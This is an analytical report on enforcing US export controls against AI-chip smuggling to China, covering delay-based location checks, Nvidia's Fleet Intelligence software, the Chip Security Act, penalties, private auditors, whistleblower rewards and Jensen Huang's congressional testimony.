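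The chip is usually much closer than the limit because indirect cable routes, queues in network equipment, and the time the chip needs to sign all add to the delay. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the network was busy, so the landmark can send many challenges and use the fastest reply.

Singapore is about 2,600 km from Shenzhen, so a signal would take at least 26 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back. Hainan, the nearest part of China, is about 2,000 km away, which lowers the minimum to 20 milliseconds. If a chip's reply reaches a Singapore landmark in less time than that, the chip is not in China. A server in a Singapore data centre should normally reply well within the limit. The margin is smaller in other places. The distances below are approximate straight lines, and real cables are longer.

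| Landmark in | Nearest part of China | Distance | Shortest possible round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan | 2,000 km | 20 ms |
| Bangkok | Yunnan | 830 km | 8 ms |
| Taipei | Fujian coast | 180 km | 2 ms |

Taiwan would need several landmarks. Kaohsiung, in the south of the island, is about 300 km from Taipei, so a server there would take at least 3 milliseconds to reply to a landmark in Taipei. A server in Fujian could reply sooner, so the Taipei landmark alone could not confirm that the Kaohsiung server was in Taiwan. A landmark in Kaohsiung would solve that problem. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmarks near the places where diversion is most likely.

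*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining distance estimates from several landmarks to find a chip's most likely location. An export check can be simpler and test only whether the chip could be where its owner declared. Each landmark's reading puts the chip somewhere inside a circle around that landmark, and the declared site must lie inside all of the circles.

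*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a rented cloud processor. The measurements ruled out 9 of 11 false data-centre locations and accepted the true one. One of the 169 probes that replied reported a time that was physically impossible for its registered location, because its operator had registered it in the wrong place. Whoever runs such probes therefore has to verify their locations too.

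A determined smuggler can distort the location readings. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governments should require such hardware to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does, rather than prevent it entirely. By that standard, a location check can be useful if it regularly gives investigators a reason to visit.

### Which diversions it can detect

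After the Madrid company in the earlier example sold its 20 servers to Shenzhen, a landmark in Madrid would have stopped receiving quick replies from them. Any reply from Shenzhen would have taken at least about 105 milliseconds. The builder could have noticed the change even if nobody in the chain admitted to a resale.

The builder might also learn something if the servers stopped replying altogether, but only if it knew where they were supposed to be. This is why Avellar and Grunewald want to combine the check with an ownership registry. Without a registry, the builder can't use a landmark to tell whether a chip has left Madrid or was never there.

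A recent case shows what the check could add to the paperwork. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Bloomberg found Nvidia Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre reportedly linked to Alice Huang, the businesswoman behind Megaspeed, and that Gigabyte confirmed it had shipped the servers to a Malaysian customer. If the servers had been answering a landmark in Kuala Lumpur, about 3,700 km from Shanghai, their replies would have taken at least 37 milliseconds.

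The check works only once someone connects the chip to power and a network. Avellar and Grunewald warn that it can't detect diversion during shipping or storage. An honest buyer's servers may also fail to respond during installation, which can take four to five months. If Super Micro had allowed Company-1 that long before treating a lack of response as suspicious, it would have had no warning from the check until autumn 2025, months after the alleged shipments to China. Super Micro could have done better by withholding each new batch until the previous one had responded from the declared site.

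Some lawful data centres never connect their chips to the internet, for security reasons, and an official would have to visit those.

The location can also be right when the sale is illegal. If a distributor supplies a Chinese-owned company in Frankfurt without a licence, the servers' response times will still be consistent with Frankfurt. The same is true if the owner sells the servers to another company in the same building, or rents them to a Chinese developer in breach of the November 2026 rule on remote computing. Response times may also not show which country a chip is in. A 5-millisecond reply to a Singapore landmark is consistent with a server in Singapore, across the border in Johor, or on several Indonesian islands, and moving a controlled chip between those countries can need a licence.

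### Nvidia's location software

Engineers have already run a rudimentary version of the check on H100 chips, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Alphabet has used something similar to track its own AI chips across its data centres and protect them from theft, according to two unnamed sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. But Alphabet owns both the chips and the buildings, so it doesn't need a customer's cooperation.

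The system is cheap by the industry's standards. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip, and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. Nvidia's data-centre revenue is $89 billion a quarter, or about $12.5 million every 18 minutes. The estimates don't include the cost of the investigators who would have to follow up missing replies.

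Nvidia announced its own software in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. The software estimates a chip's location from the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers. PC Guide reports that the accuracy is said to be similar to looking up an internet address, which usually identifies the right country. Nvidia marketed the software mainly as a tool for keeping data centres running well, and described it as an opt-in service that the customer installs. A small program on each server sends data such as temperature, power use and errors to Nvidia's cloud service, but can't change how the chips run. Nvidia also said its processors had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

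The software also checks the chips' identity and condition. Nvidia says in a technical post that the software collects measurements from the chip, which signs them using certificates stored on it. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or fail, daily or on demand. This process, called attestation, would expose a dummy chip or altered firmware, but it is available only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, but cannot verify them this way.

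Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software could do little about smuggling while it was voluntary, because operators could decline it. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring it for cloud companies in South-East Asia that wanted to become official partners, who get preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software.

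Nvidia went further on 30 November, the day before Jensen Huang was due to testify to Congress, and said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. According to Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security and export control compliance programs*, Nvidia said the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits.

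That wording leaves much up to the customer. A neocloud that wants to keep buying from Nvidia has a reason to take part, but a front company that already has its servers does not. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and didn't say exactly how it would verify locations during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for companies that fail to comply.

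Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 processors. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 466,000 chips were smuggled into China through 2025. The software probably covers very few of them, since smugglers have no reason to enrol.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location checking. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted rules to track AI chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. A bipartisan group of eight representatives introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May that year. Reuters (2025) reported that the bill would require manufacturers to build location verification into chips before exporting them.

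The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 in March 2026 to approve an amended version of the bill. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version doesn't require location tracking or remote shut-off, accepts some existing business practices as security mechanisms, and lets the commerce secretary waive parts of the rules if they would harm American competitiveness. Avellar and Grunewald's quotation from the bill, which refers to mechanisms that "implement location verification", therefore makes it seem stricter than the version the committee approved.

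Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the Act at length but disclaims any legal experience. The Act requires exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits or inventories also qualify. The Commerce Department would decide which to require, so it could choose a delay-based check or accept on-site audits or inventories instead.

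The text gives Commerce a year after enactment to impose that requirement, up from 180 days in the May 2025 version. Within the same year, the department would also have to issue a rule requiring companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted location. Companies would first have a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. BIS would then learn of missing chips that a seller might otherwise not report. Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026 with those deadlines, the stronger mechanisms might not be required until the end of 2030.

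Citing unnamed people, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had cleared the bill, with minimal changes, for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on the package. Eastland describes the requirement as a choice between "location tracking or inventory monitoring". Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, has said every chip that leaves the country should be "tagged", but inventory monitoring wouldn't do that.

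### Is the technology ready?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's questions. Nvidia has since told customers to install software that estimates location, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

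The complaint that the technology is untested is fairer. Trade associations want developers to validate it at a global scale before the law requires it. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. Commerce could avoid this problem by starting with one country and publishing how often chips fail the check even though they are where their owners say they are. Singapore would be an easy place to start because of the 20-millisecond margin.

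### Privacy and the fear of a switch-off

Nvidia has argued since August 2025 that building kill switches and backdoors into chips would give hackers a way in. "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor," it said (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, 2025). This is a strong argument against a hidden command that can disable a chip, but it applies less to a location check, which only requires the chip to sign a number and send it back. New firmware can still contain mistakes that an attacker could exploit, so customers could reasonably ask for outside experts to examine it.

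Customers may also not want Nvidia or the US government to know where all their chips are. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure device, attached to the chip, that could contact a landmark without identifying itself, work out its own location, and then certify only that it was in an allowed area, typically with country-level precision. Such devices aren't yet part of ordinary AI servers. But even a simple delay check reveals less about a customer's business than the workload and power readings that Fleet Intelligence already collects.

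Buyers have some reason to fear a remote switch-off, since Foster's original plan would have stopped unlicensed chips from starting. *5G CATS* warns that a lock which erases a chip's key after one failed check would disable honest chips, even if 99.9 per cent of honest replies arrived within the time limit. At that rate, with one check a day, a network of 100,000 honest chips would lose about 100 on the first day, and each chip would have roughly a 31 per cent chance of losing its key within a year (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵).

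*5G CATS* instead proposes short "execution leases". A chip that missed a check would pause until it passed the next one, and a statistical test over many checks would identify chips that failed suspiciously often. This is much safer, but a cloud company might still refuse to buy hardware that could stop in the middle of a customer's job. Export enforcement doesn't require stopping the chip, since a missed reply could lead to a telephone call and then a visit. Neither Nvidia's software nor the committee's version of the bill requires chips to be switched off, although buyers may wonder what Commerce would later count as a stronger mechanism.

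The network connection also affects how precisely a chip can be located. In that study, honest replies over ordinary 5G took about 27 to 57 milliseconds. Even the fastest would be consistent with a chip 2,700 km away, farther than Singapore is from Shenzhen. In simulation, a special low-latency service narrowed the variation to 2.6 milliseconds, but most data centres have wired connections that should make such a service unnecessary.

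### China's objections and the chips already sold

China has treated proposals to track chips as a security threat. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A location requirement could give Beijing another reason to discourage companies from buying Nvidia's chips, including licensed ones, and encourage them to buy from Huawei. Supporters of the bill can reply that the controls are meant to stop buyers in China from getting smuggled chips, so it helps if those buyers refuse chips that can be located. The commercial risk is greater in countries such as Indonesia or Brazil, where Nvidia wants lawful customers to trust its hardware.

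Adding the check to older chips is a more practical problem. Avellar and Grunewald expect manufacturers to do it through a firmware update. The H100 prototype suggests that Hopper chips could support the check, even though Fleet Intelligence doesn't offer attestation on them. An honest owner might install the update to keep its warranty or its access to new chips, but someone running smuggled H100s in Shenzhen has no such incentive.

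Manufacturers could add a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that this would take perhaps one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit. Technicians would need access to every server, so the retrofits too would mainly reach owners who were complying with export controls.

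The committee's text could apply to some older chips when they change hands, because it covers reexports and transfers within a foreign country as well as new exports. A Malaysian data centre selling its used H100s in 2028 might first have to make sure they had an approved mechanism. If Commerce had chosen a delay-based check, the next owner would receive chips that could reply to timing requests from a landmark server.

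## Audits, penalties and liability

Checking buyers carefully will lose a seller some good customers, and there is usually no penalty for carelessness even if the chips reach China. Inspections and location software can reveal that chips are missing, but a seller has little reason to use them unless it faces some penalty for failing to check.

### What a careful check costs the seller

Consider again the distributor whose customer in Lisbon ordered 50 servers. At the round price of $280,000 each, the order is worth $14 million. Suppose the distributor makes a 5 per cent profit, or $700,000. As in the earlier example of 1,000 buyers, 2 per cent of such customers are fronts, and a fairly good check flags 70 per cent of the fronts and 5 per cent of the honest customers. Suppose also that the check costs $10,000 and that every flagged customer buys elsewhere. On average, checking an order then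 costs the distributor about $54,000:

- $10,000 for the work
- $34,300 in lost profit from honest customers (0.98 × 0.05 × $700,000)
- $9,800 in lost profit from fronts (0.02 × 0.7 × $700,000)

A distributor that saw no red flags usually isn't liable when a customer diverts the servers, so checking on customers hardly reduces the penalties it can expect. It still has some commercial reasons to be careful, because Nvidia or a server builder may stop supplying a distributor whose customers keep losing servers.

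### Profits and penalties

A smuggler can make far more than 5 per cent. The Financial Times found in 2025 that eight-chip B200 servers sold in China for about 50 per cent more than similar servers in the United States. At that premium, a smuggler who bought the 50 servers for $14 million could sell them for $21 million, leaving $7 million for transport, false papers, middlemen and profit.

The maximum penalties are much larger. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the EAR, a person who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of up to roughly $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For the 50 servers, that would be $28 million, four times the smuggler's $7 million. Even if he kept the $7 million, he would lose money on average if he had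 to pay the penalty more than one time in four.

Epoch AI's median assumption is that investigators detect a quarter of diversion, and at that rate this smuggler would come close to breaking even. But investigators can detect a diversion without identifying the smuggler, and BIS can identify him without collecting the fine. If he paid in only half of the detected cases, his expected penalty would be $3.5 million. This calculation leaves out prison, which is also a deterrent, at least for people whom American officers can arrest.

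In February 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making machines, for exports to a company on the Entity List. BIS describes this as the statutory maximum, which implies that the exports were worth about $126 million. In July 2025, the chip-design software company Cadence agreed to pay BIS $95 million over sales to companies in China that were on the same list. Neither case involved AI chips, but both give some idea of the penalties a large American seller could face.

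Total penalties, including criminal fines and forfeitures, rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. BIS completed 53 civil cases in the 2025 financial year and imposed $108 million in penalties, most of it in the Cadence case. The other 52 cases averaged about $250,000 each, so the rise in total penalties is a poor guide to the usual case. BIS also sent 455 warning letters, more than eight for every civil case it completed.

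BIS investigations led to the conviction of 65 people and companies that year, with prison sentences totalling 2,668 months, or about 41 months per conviction. That average isn't a good guide to what a judge would give a chip smuggler, because those convicted include people who sent guns to Mexico, and one defendant's 192-month sentence was for crimes that included a cocaine conspiracy.

AI chip cases have so far produced many more charges than publicly reported sentences. In the Super Micro case, the court isn't due to sentence Sun, the broker who pleaded guilty, until more than two years after the alleged shipments. Anyone considering smuggling servers today can't yet learn from that case what penalty to expect if caught.

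### Reaching a reseller abroad

BIS can start a civil case against a foreign reseller without arresting anyone. It sends the company a charging letter, an administrative law judge hears the case if the company contests it, and the head of BIS makes the final decision. Collecting the penalty is harder because foreign courts generally don't enforce another government's fines. A trading company in Kuala Lumpur with no American assets can therefore ignore the fine.

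BIS can act faster with a temporary denial order, which it can issue without a hearing. The order bars a company from taking part in exports of American goods for up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it. Other sellers also learn from the order that they should not supply the company. But it has little effect on a front company that has already delivered its servers to Shenzhen.

If the owner lives abroad, American prosecutors usually need to extradite him to put him on trial. They obtain an indictment, then ask the country where he lives to arrest him and hand him over. Most extradition treaties require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so a request may fail where local law doesn't punish breaches of American export controls. Prosecutors may still be able to rely on a lie to a supplier, which many countries treat as fraud. The owner can challenge the request in the local courts, often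 for years.

The United States has no extradition treaty with China or Taiwan, and Chang, the former head of Super Micro's Taiwan office, remains at large there. Taiwan can prosecute people under its own law, as it is doing over the 130 servers in the Keelung case. For many foreign resellers, local prosecution is probably a more immediate threat than American prosecution.

### BIS's budget and staff

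Congress raised BIS's budget by 23 per cent for the 2026 financial year, to about $235 million. The Trump administration's request of $450 million for 2027 would nearly double it. The increase depends on Congress, and Avellar and Grunewald, writing in September 2026, did not assume Congress would approve it.

BIS has many duties besides looking for chips. In the 2025 financial year, its exporter services office answered 35,516 telephone and email enquiries, and its enforcement staff detained 705 shipments and seized 232. The agency also investigates whether imports such as steel, lumber and cars threaten national security, and says it has opened more of these investigations under the current administration than under any previous one. More enforcement officers would help with AI chips only if BIS kept them on that work.

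Better software could make some of those officers more productive. Avellar and Grunewald propose an online platform that would compare a seller's reports with its licences and export filings, and flag customers missing from the reports. Deciding what to do with the alerts would be the hard part. If the platform produced 1,000 a month and each took an officer three hours to review, BIS would need about 20 full-time staff for the reviews, not counting visits.

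Money may not be the only constraint on enforcement. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren's accusation that the Commerce Department cleared Nvidia's exports and "reportedly muzzled" investigators who were looking into Megaspeed. The department has defended its handling of the case. Senators of both parties voted to subpoena the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, if he fails to attend a hearing on 17 December, according to WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing*.

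### Private auditors

Private companies could do some of the checking for BIS. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit independent auditors, much as governments rely on accountants to examine company finances. No such system exists for chip exports. They refer to a fuller proposal by Onni Aarne and Grunewald, *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, in which companies would compete to do work that BIS doesn't have the staff for.

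BIS could audit sellers' KYC records. It would first set a threshold, such as a certain number of chips bought within 12 months. For every customer above the threshold, the seller would obtain a report from an accredited auditor or screening service. The report would identify the customer's owners and sites, list any red flags and how the seller resolved them, and rate the risk as low, medium or high. BIS's software would check for missing reports, and its officers would read the reports rated high-risk.

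Sellers could evade this by not reporting that a customer had crossed the threshold. Avellar and Grunewald expect the software to catch many of these omissions by comparing the reports with shipping records. But it might not recognise that two customers have the same hidden owner. If the threshold were 500 chips, a smuggler could stay below it by ordering 400 through each of two front companies. American export filings also leave out servers shipped straight from Taiwan, so BIS would need another record of those sales.

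A KYC audit also examines the seller's work rather than the buyer's honesty. The distributor in the Lisbon example would pass, because it asked sensible questions and kept the answers. A complicit seller would find it harder to pass. If the rules also covered domestic sales, an auditor could have asked Bitworks for its file on Janford, the supposed estate agent, without revealing Bitworks' customers to its competitors. Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits "medium" for effectiveness, which seems reasonable if the audits mainly find sellers who don't check at all.

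The strongest objection to private auditors is that the company under audit would normally choose and pay them. An auditor that often finds problems may lose clients to one that doesn't. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor to inspect the servers. BIS could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation, but only after discovering that its reports were wrong.

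BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund that all sellers pay into. Esther Duflo and other economists tested a similar change in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring the auditors who measured their pollution. In a randomised trial, some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor who was paid from a central fund and whose measurements could be rechecked. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

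That evidence about auditors' incentives is encouraging, but repeating a chimney measurement is easier than rechecking who secretly owns a company. BIS would need to repeat some audits itself, perhaps by including a few customers it already knew to be fronts and seeing which auditors noticed. It would also have to stop auditors from selling other services to the same exporters.

Auditors could also examine data centres that rent chips to Chinese customers. Avellar and Grunewald propose checking bills, usage records and the logs that show which chips each customer could use. From these, an auditor could estimate a customer's total computation by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed used and the time they ran.

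The November 2026 rule instead limits how much computing power restricted companies can access at one time. A data centre that gives them 758 H100s for a day exceeds the limit, while one that gives them 400 for a year does not, even though the second arrangement allows far more work. An auditor enforcing the rule would therefore need to check the largest number of chips available to restricted customers on any day, not the annual total.

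The audit would cover only one provider, so a Chinese company could stay under the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of three unconnected data centres. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. That would help if BIS later wanted to limit each customer's total, but cloud companies would be telling competitors about their best clients.

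### Rewards for whistleblowers

An employee may know about a diversion long before an auditor does. In the scheme prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case, for example, people had to repack the real servers in unmarked boxes and set up the replicas. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay such people to come forward. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a whistleblower whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected. The bill would also forbid employers to dismiss or harass employees who lawfully reported violations.

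The reward would be between $25 million and $76 million on a fine the size of Applied Materials'. It would be only $25,000 to $75,000 on a $250,000 fine, which may not make up for a lost career. A whistleblower who exposed a front company with no assets might receive nothing, because BIS would have no fine to share. The rewards would therefore work best against large firms with money, such as server builders and established distributors, whose employees are also the most likely to know the rules.

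The bill would require BIS to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. Meeting these deadlines would probably be the biggest practical difficulty, because BIS is understaffed and large rewards attract mistaken and malicious reports as well as good ones. The bill would create a fund from export-control fines to finance the programme, but BIS would have to hire investigators before their cases produced any fines.

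The risk seems worth taking, because Singapore's investigation of the Aperia servers began with an anonymous tip, and one informant inside a smuggling operation can tell investigators which warehouse to visit. BIS could keep the workload down by setting a high standard for a "credible" report.

The Senate had passed the bill by late May 2026. Edwards (2025) reported in *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Strengthen AI Chip Export Control Enforcement* that Representatives Tom Kean and Julie Johnson had introduced a House version in December 2025. On 4 December 2026, Eastland named three other chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, that congressional leaders had cleared for the annual defence package, but didn't mention this one. If the House doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to start again.

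### Liability without knowledge

Congress could also fine sellers when their customers divert chips, even if the sellers didn't know about the diversion. Suppose the distributor in the Lisbon example were fined $28 million, twice the value of the sale, whenever investigators traced a diversion to one of its orders, and that they traced a quarter of diversions. Without a check, its expected fine on each order would be $140,000 (0.02 × 0.25 × $28 million). By stopping 70 per cent of the fronts, the check would reduce the expected fine to $42,000.

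A third possibility is a negligence rule, which would make the distributor liable only if it had skipped a legally required check.

| Liability rule | Expected fine without the check | Expected fine with the check | Saving from the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only with knowledge | About zero | About zero | About zero |
| For every diversion | $140,000 | $42,000 | $98,000 |
| Only if the seller skipped the check | $140,000 | Zero | $140,000 |

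The check costs about $54,000 an order, so it would pay for itself under either of the stricter rules. But at a 10 per cent profit margin, the distributor would lose more from each customer it turned away, raising the cost to $98,200. That is slightly more than the $98,000 the check would save if the distributor were liable for every diversion. Under the negligence rule, the distributor would still gain about $42,000.

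The main objection to liability for every diversion is that it punishes sellers who did everything right. A distributor that checked the Lisbon company carefully could still lose $28 million, 40 times its profit on the order, because the customer deceived it. Many distributors couldn't survive that loss. They would probably stop selling to young or foreign companies and keep to a few well-known cloud providers, whatever the real risk. Some resellers would put each large sale through a separate company with no assets, which couldn't pay if the chips were diverted.

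The negligence rule protects honest sellers better, but BIS would have to define the required check. Sellers could satisfy a short list without learning much about their buyers, while a vague standard such as "reasonable care" would leave them guessing what a court would expect. BIS has moved slightly in this direction with the November rule, which presumes that a seller has knowledge if it ships to a data centre that won't say who its customers are.

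In the dispute over OBON, US officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed that the Bangkok company lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space its servers needed, according to Dent. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres running. Prosecutors would currently have to prove that Nvidia had knowledge in the legal sense, but a negligence rule would let them argue that any competent seller would have asked where the servers were going.

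Nvidia rejects that argument. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that American companies follow the laws "as they are, not as America's critics wish they were". This is a fair defence of past sales, because a company shouldn't be penalised for failing to meet a standard that didn't exist, but it isn't an argument against changing the standard for future sales.

### Licences for more countries

A licence requirement means the government examines the buyer before the chips are exported, so less depends on the seller's incentives. The November rule lets BIS extend its new requirement beyond the first five countries. According to A&O Shearman, the commerce secretary can designate others after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. BIS could therefore respond if smugglers moved from Thailand to, say, the Philippines.

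This burdens lawful buyers first. BIS took an average of 62 days to process licence applications in 2025. A Malaysian cloud company that needs a licence for every order could lose a customer in that time to an American-owned competitor that doesn't need one. Each new country would also add applications, leaving officers less time to investigate each buyer. A smuggler with a convincing front company might then get a licence, which would make its next supplier less suspicious.

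BIS could reduce this burden by quickly approving repeat orders from companies whose servers had already been inspected. It would still need to visit those companies occasionally, because a good first inspection doesn't show what a company will do with later orders.

### Nvidia's new controls and the hearings

Nvidia changed its organisation in November 2026, while Congress was investigating its dealings with Megaspeed. On 17 November, its board set up a committee on national security and export controls, which will meet at least quarterly and consult independent experts, according to Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns*. On 30 November, Nvidia created the post of chief compliance officer and began considering outside candidates. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the officer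 will answer to both the chief executive and the board. A new vice-president will lead a team that assesses the national-security risks of products and customers.

Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers after delivery and would apply the new remote-access rules worldwide. It supports legislation to give those rules a firmer legal basis. The compliance officer's direct line to the board may be the most useful change, because an officer who answers only to the chief executive could find it hard to block a sale the chief executive wants.

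Jensen Huang's testimony suggests why Nvidia needed a clearer line of reporting. He gave the House a closed-door interview on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him in public two days later. He told senators that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had put Megaspeed on the "no sell" list after Megaspeed blocked some inspections, as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports. That was in June 2025. Huang said he learned of the decision "sometime later" and couldn't recall when, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

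In November 2025, five months after Teter's decision, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Warren accused him of lying. Huang replied that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. Huang's claim doesn't strictly contradict Teter's decision, because a seller can drop a customer over doubts alone. But investors who heard the claim would have wanted to know that a major customer had blocked inspections.

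In the House interview, Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to a count by the committees reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). The Republican chairmen of the two committees accused him of "willful blindness". The phrase resembles the legal test for knowledge, but the accusation was a political judgement, not a finding that Nvidia had broken the law. Teter gave separate evidence to the House committees on 2 December. Afterwards, Brian Mast, one of the chairmen, compared Nvidia's controls to those of "a video game chip making company", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

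Huang admitted to the Senate that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had complied with the law and had never knowingly diverted anything. He blamed the length of the supply chain and argued that "no company alone can stop smuggling". When Senator Dave McCormick asked who was behind Nvidia's rapid growth in Singapore, Huang said it was harder to know "our customers' customers", and McCormick asked whether he had even been trying.

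Nvidia can't see every resale, as Huang says, but it can decide whom to supply, and a reseller that needs next year's chips has a strong reason to answer its questions. Nvidia chose to require foreign cloud companies to use location software, which shows that it can impose conditions well beyond what the law requires. It announced that condition the day before Huang's House interview, which suggests that political pressure had more effect than the threat of a fine.

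Financial pressure may have contributed too. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* says a credit-rating agency warned of a possible downgrade, citing the diversion allegations among other reasons. By the day of the Senate hearing, Nvidia had lost more than $1.3 trillion in market value in a month. It is unclear how much of that loss was related to smuggling, because Huang's resignation and the new export rule came in the same month. Qazinform reports that Nvidia regained nearly $1 trillion on the day it announced his return.

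The industry also argues more broadly that strict controls help foreign competitors. Huang told senators that decoupling from China would "immediately concede" between 40 and 60 per cent of the world to it, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (2026). That is mainly an argument for selling more chips to China lawfully. It is a weaker argument against checking buyers in Thailand or Singapore, because a front company that ships its servers to Shenzhen doesn't build a market for Nvidia in South-East Asia.

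The argument is stronger for honest buyers in those countries. A Malaysian company that faces a two-month wait, questions about its clients and compulsory monitoring software may look at Huawei's chips instead. How many would switch depends on whether Huawei can supply enough chips and customers can run their software on them. Nvidia has also said that Huawei's progress means Chinese buyers don't need to smuggle Nvidia's chips, but the premium the Financial Times found suggests that many still preferred them, at least in 2025.
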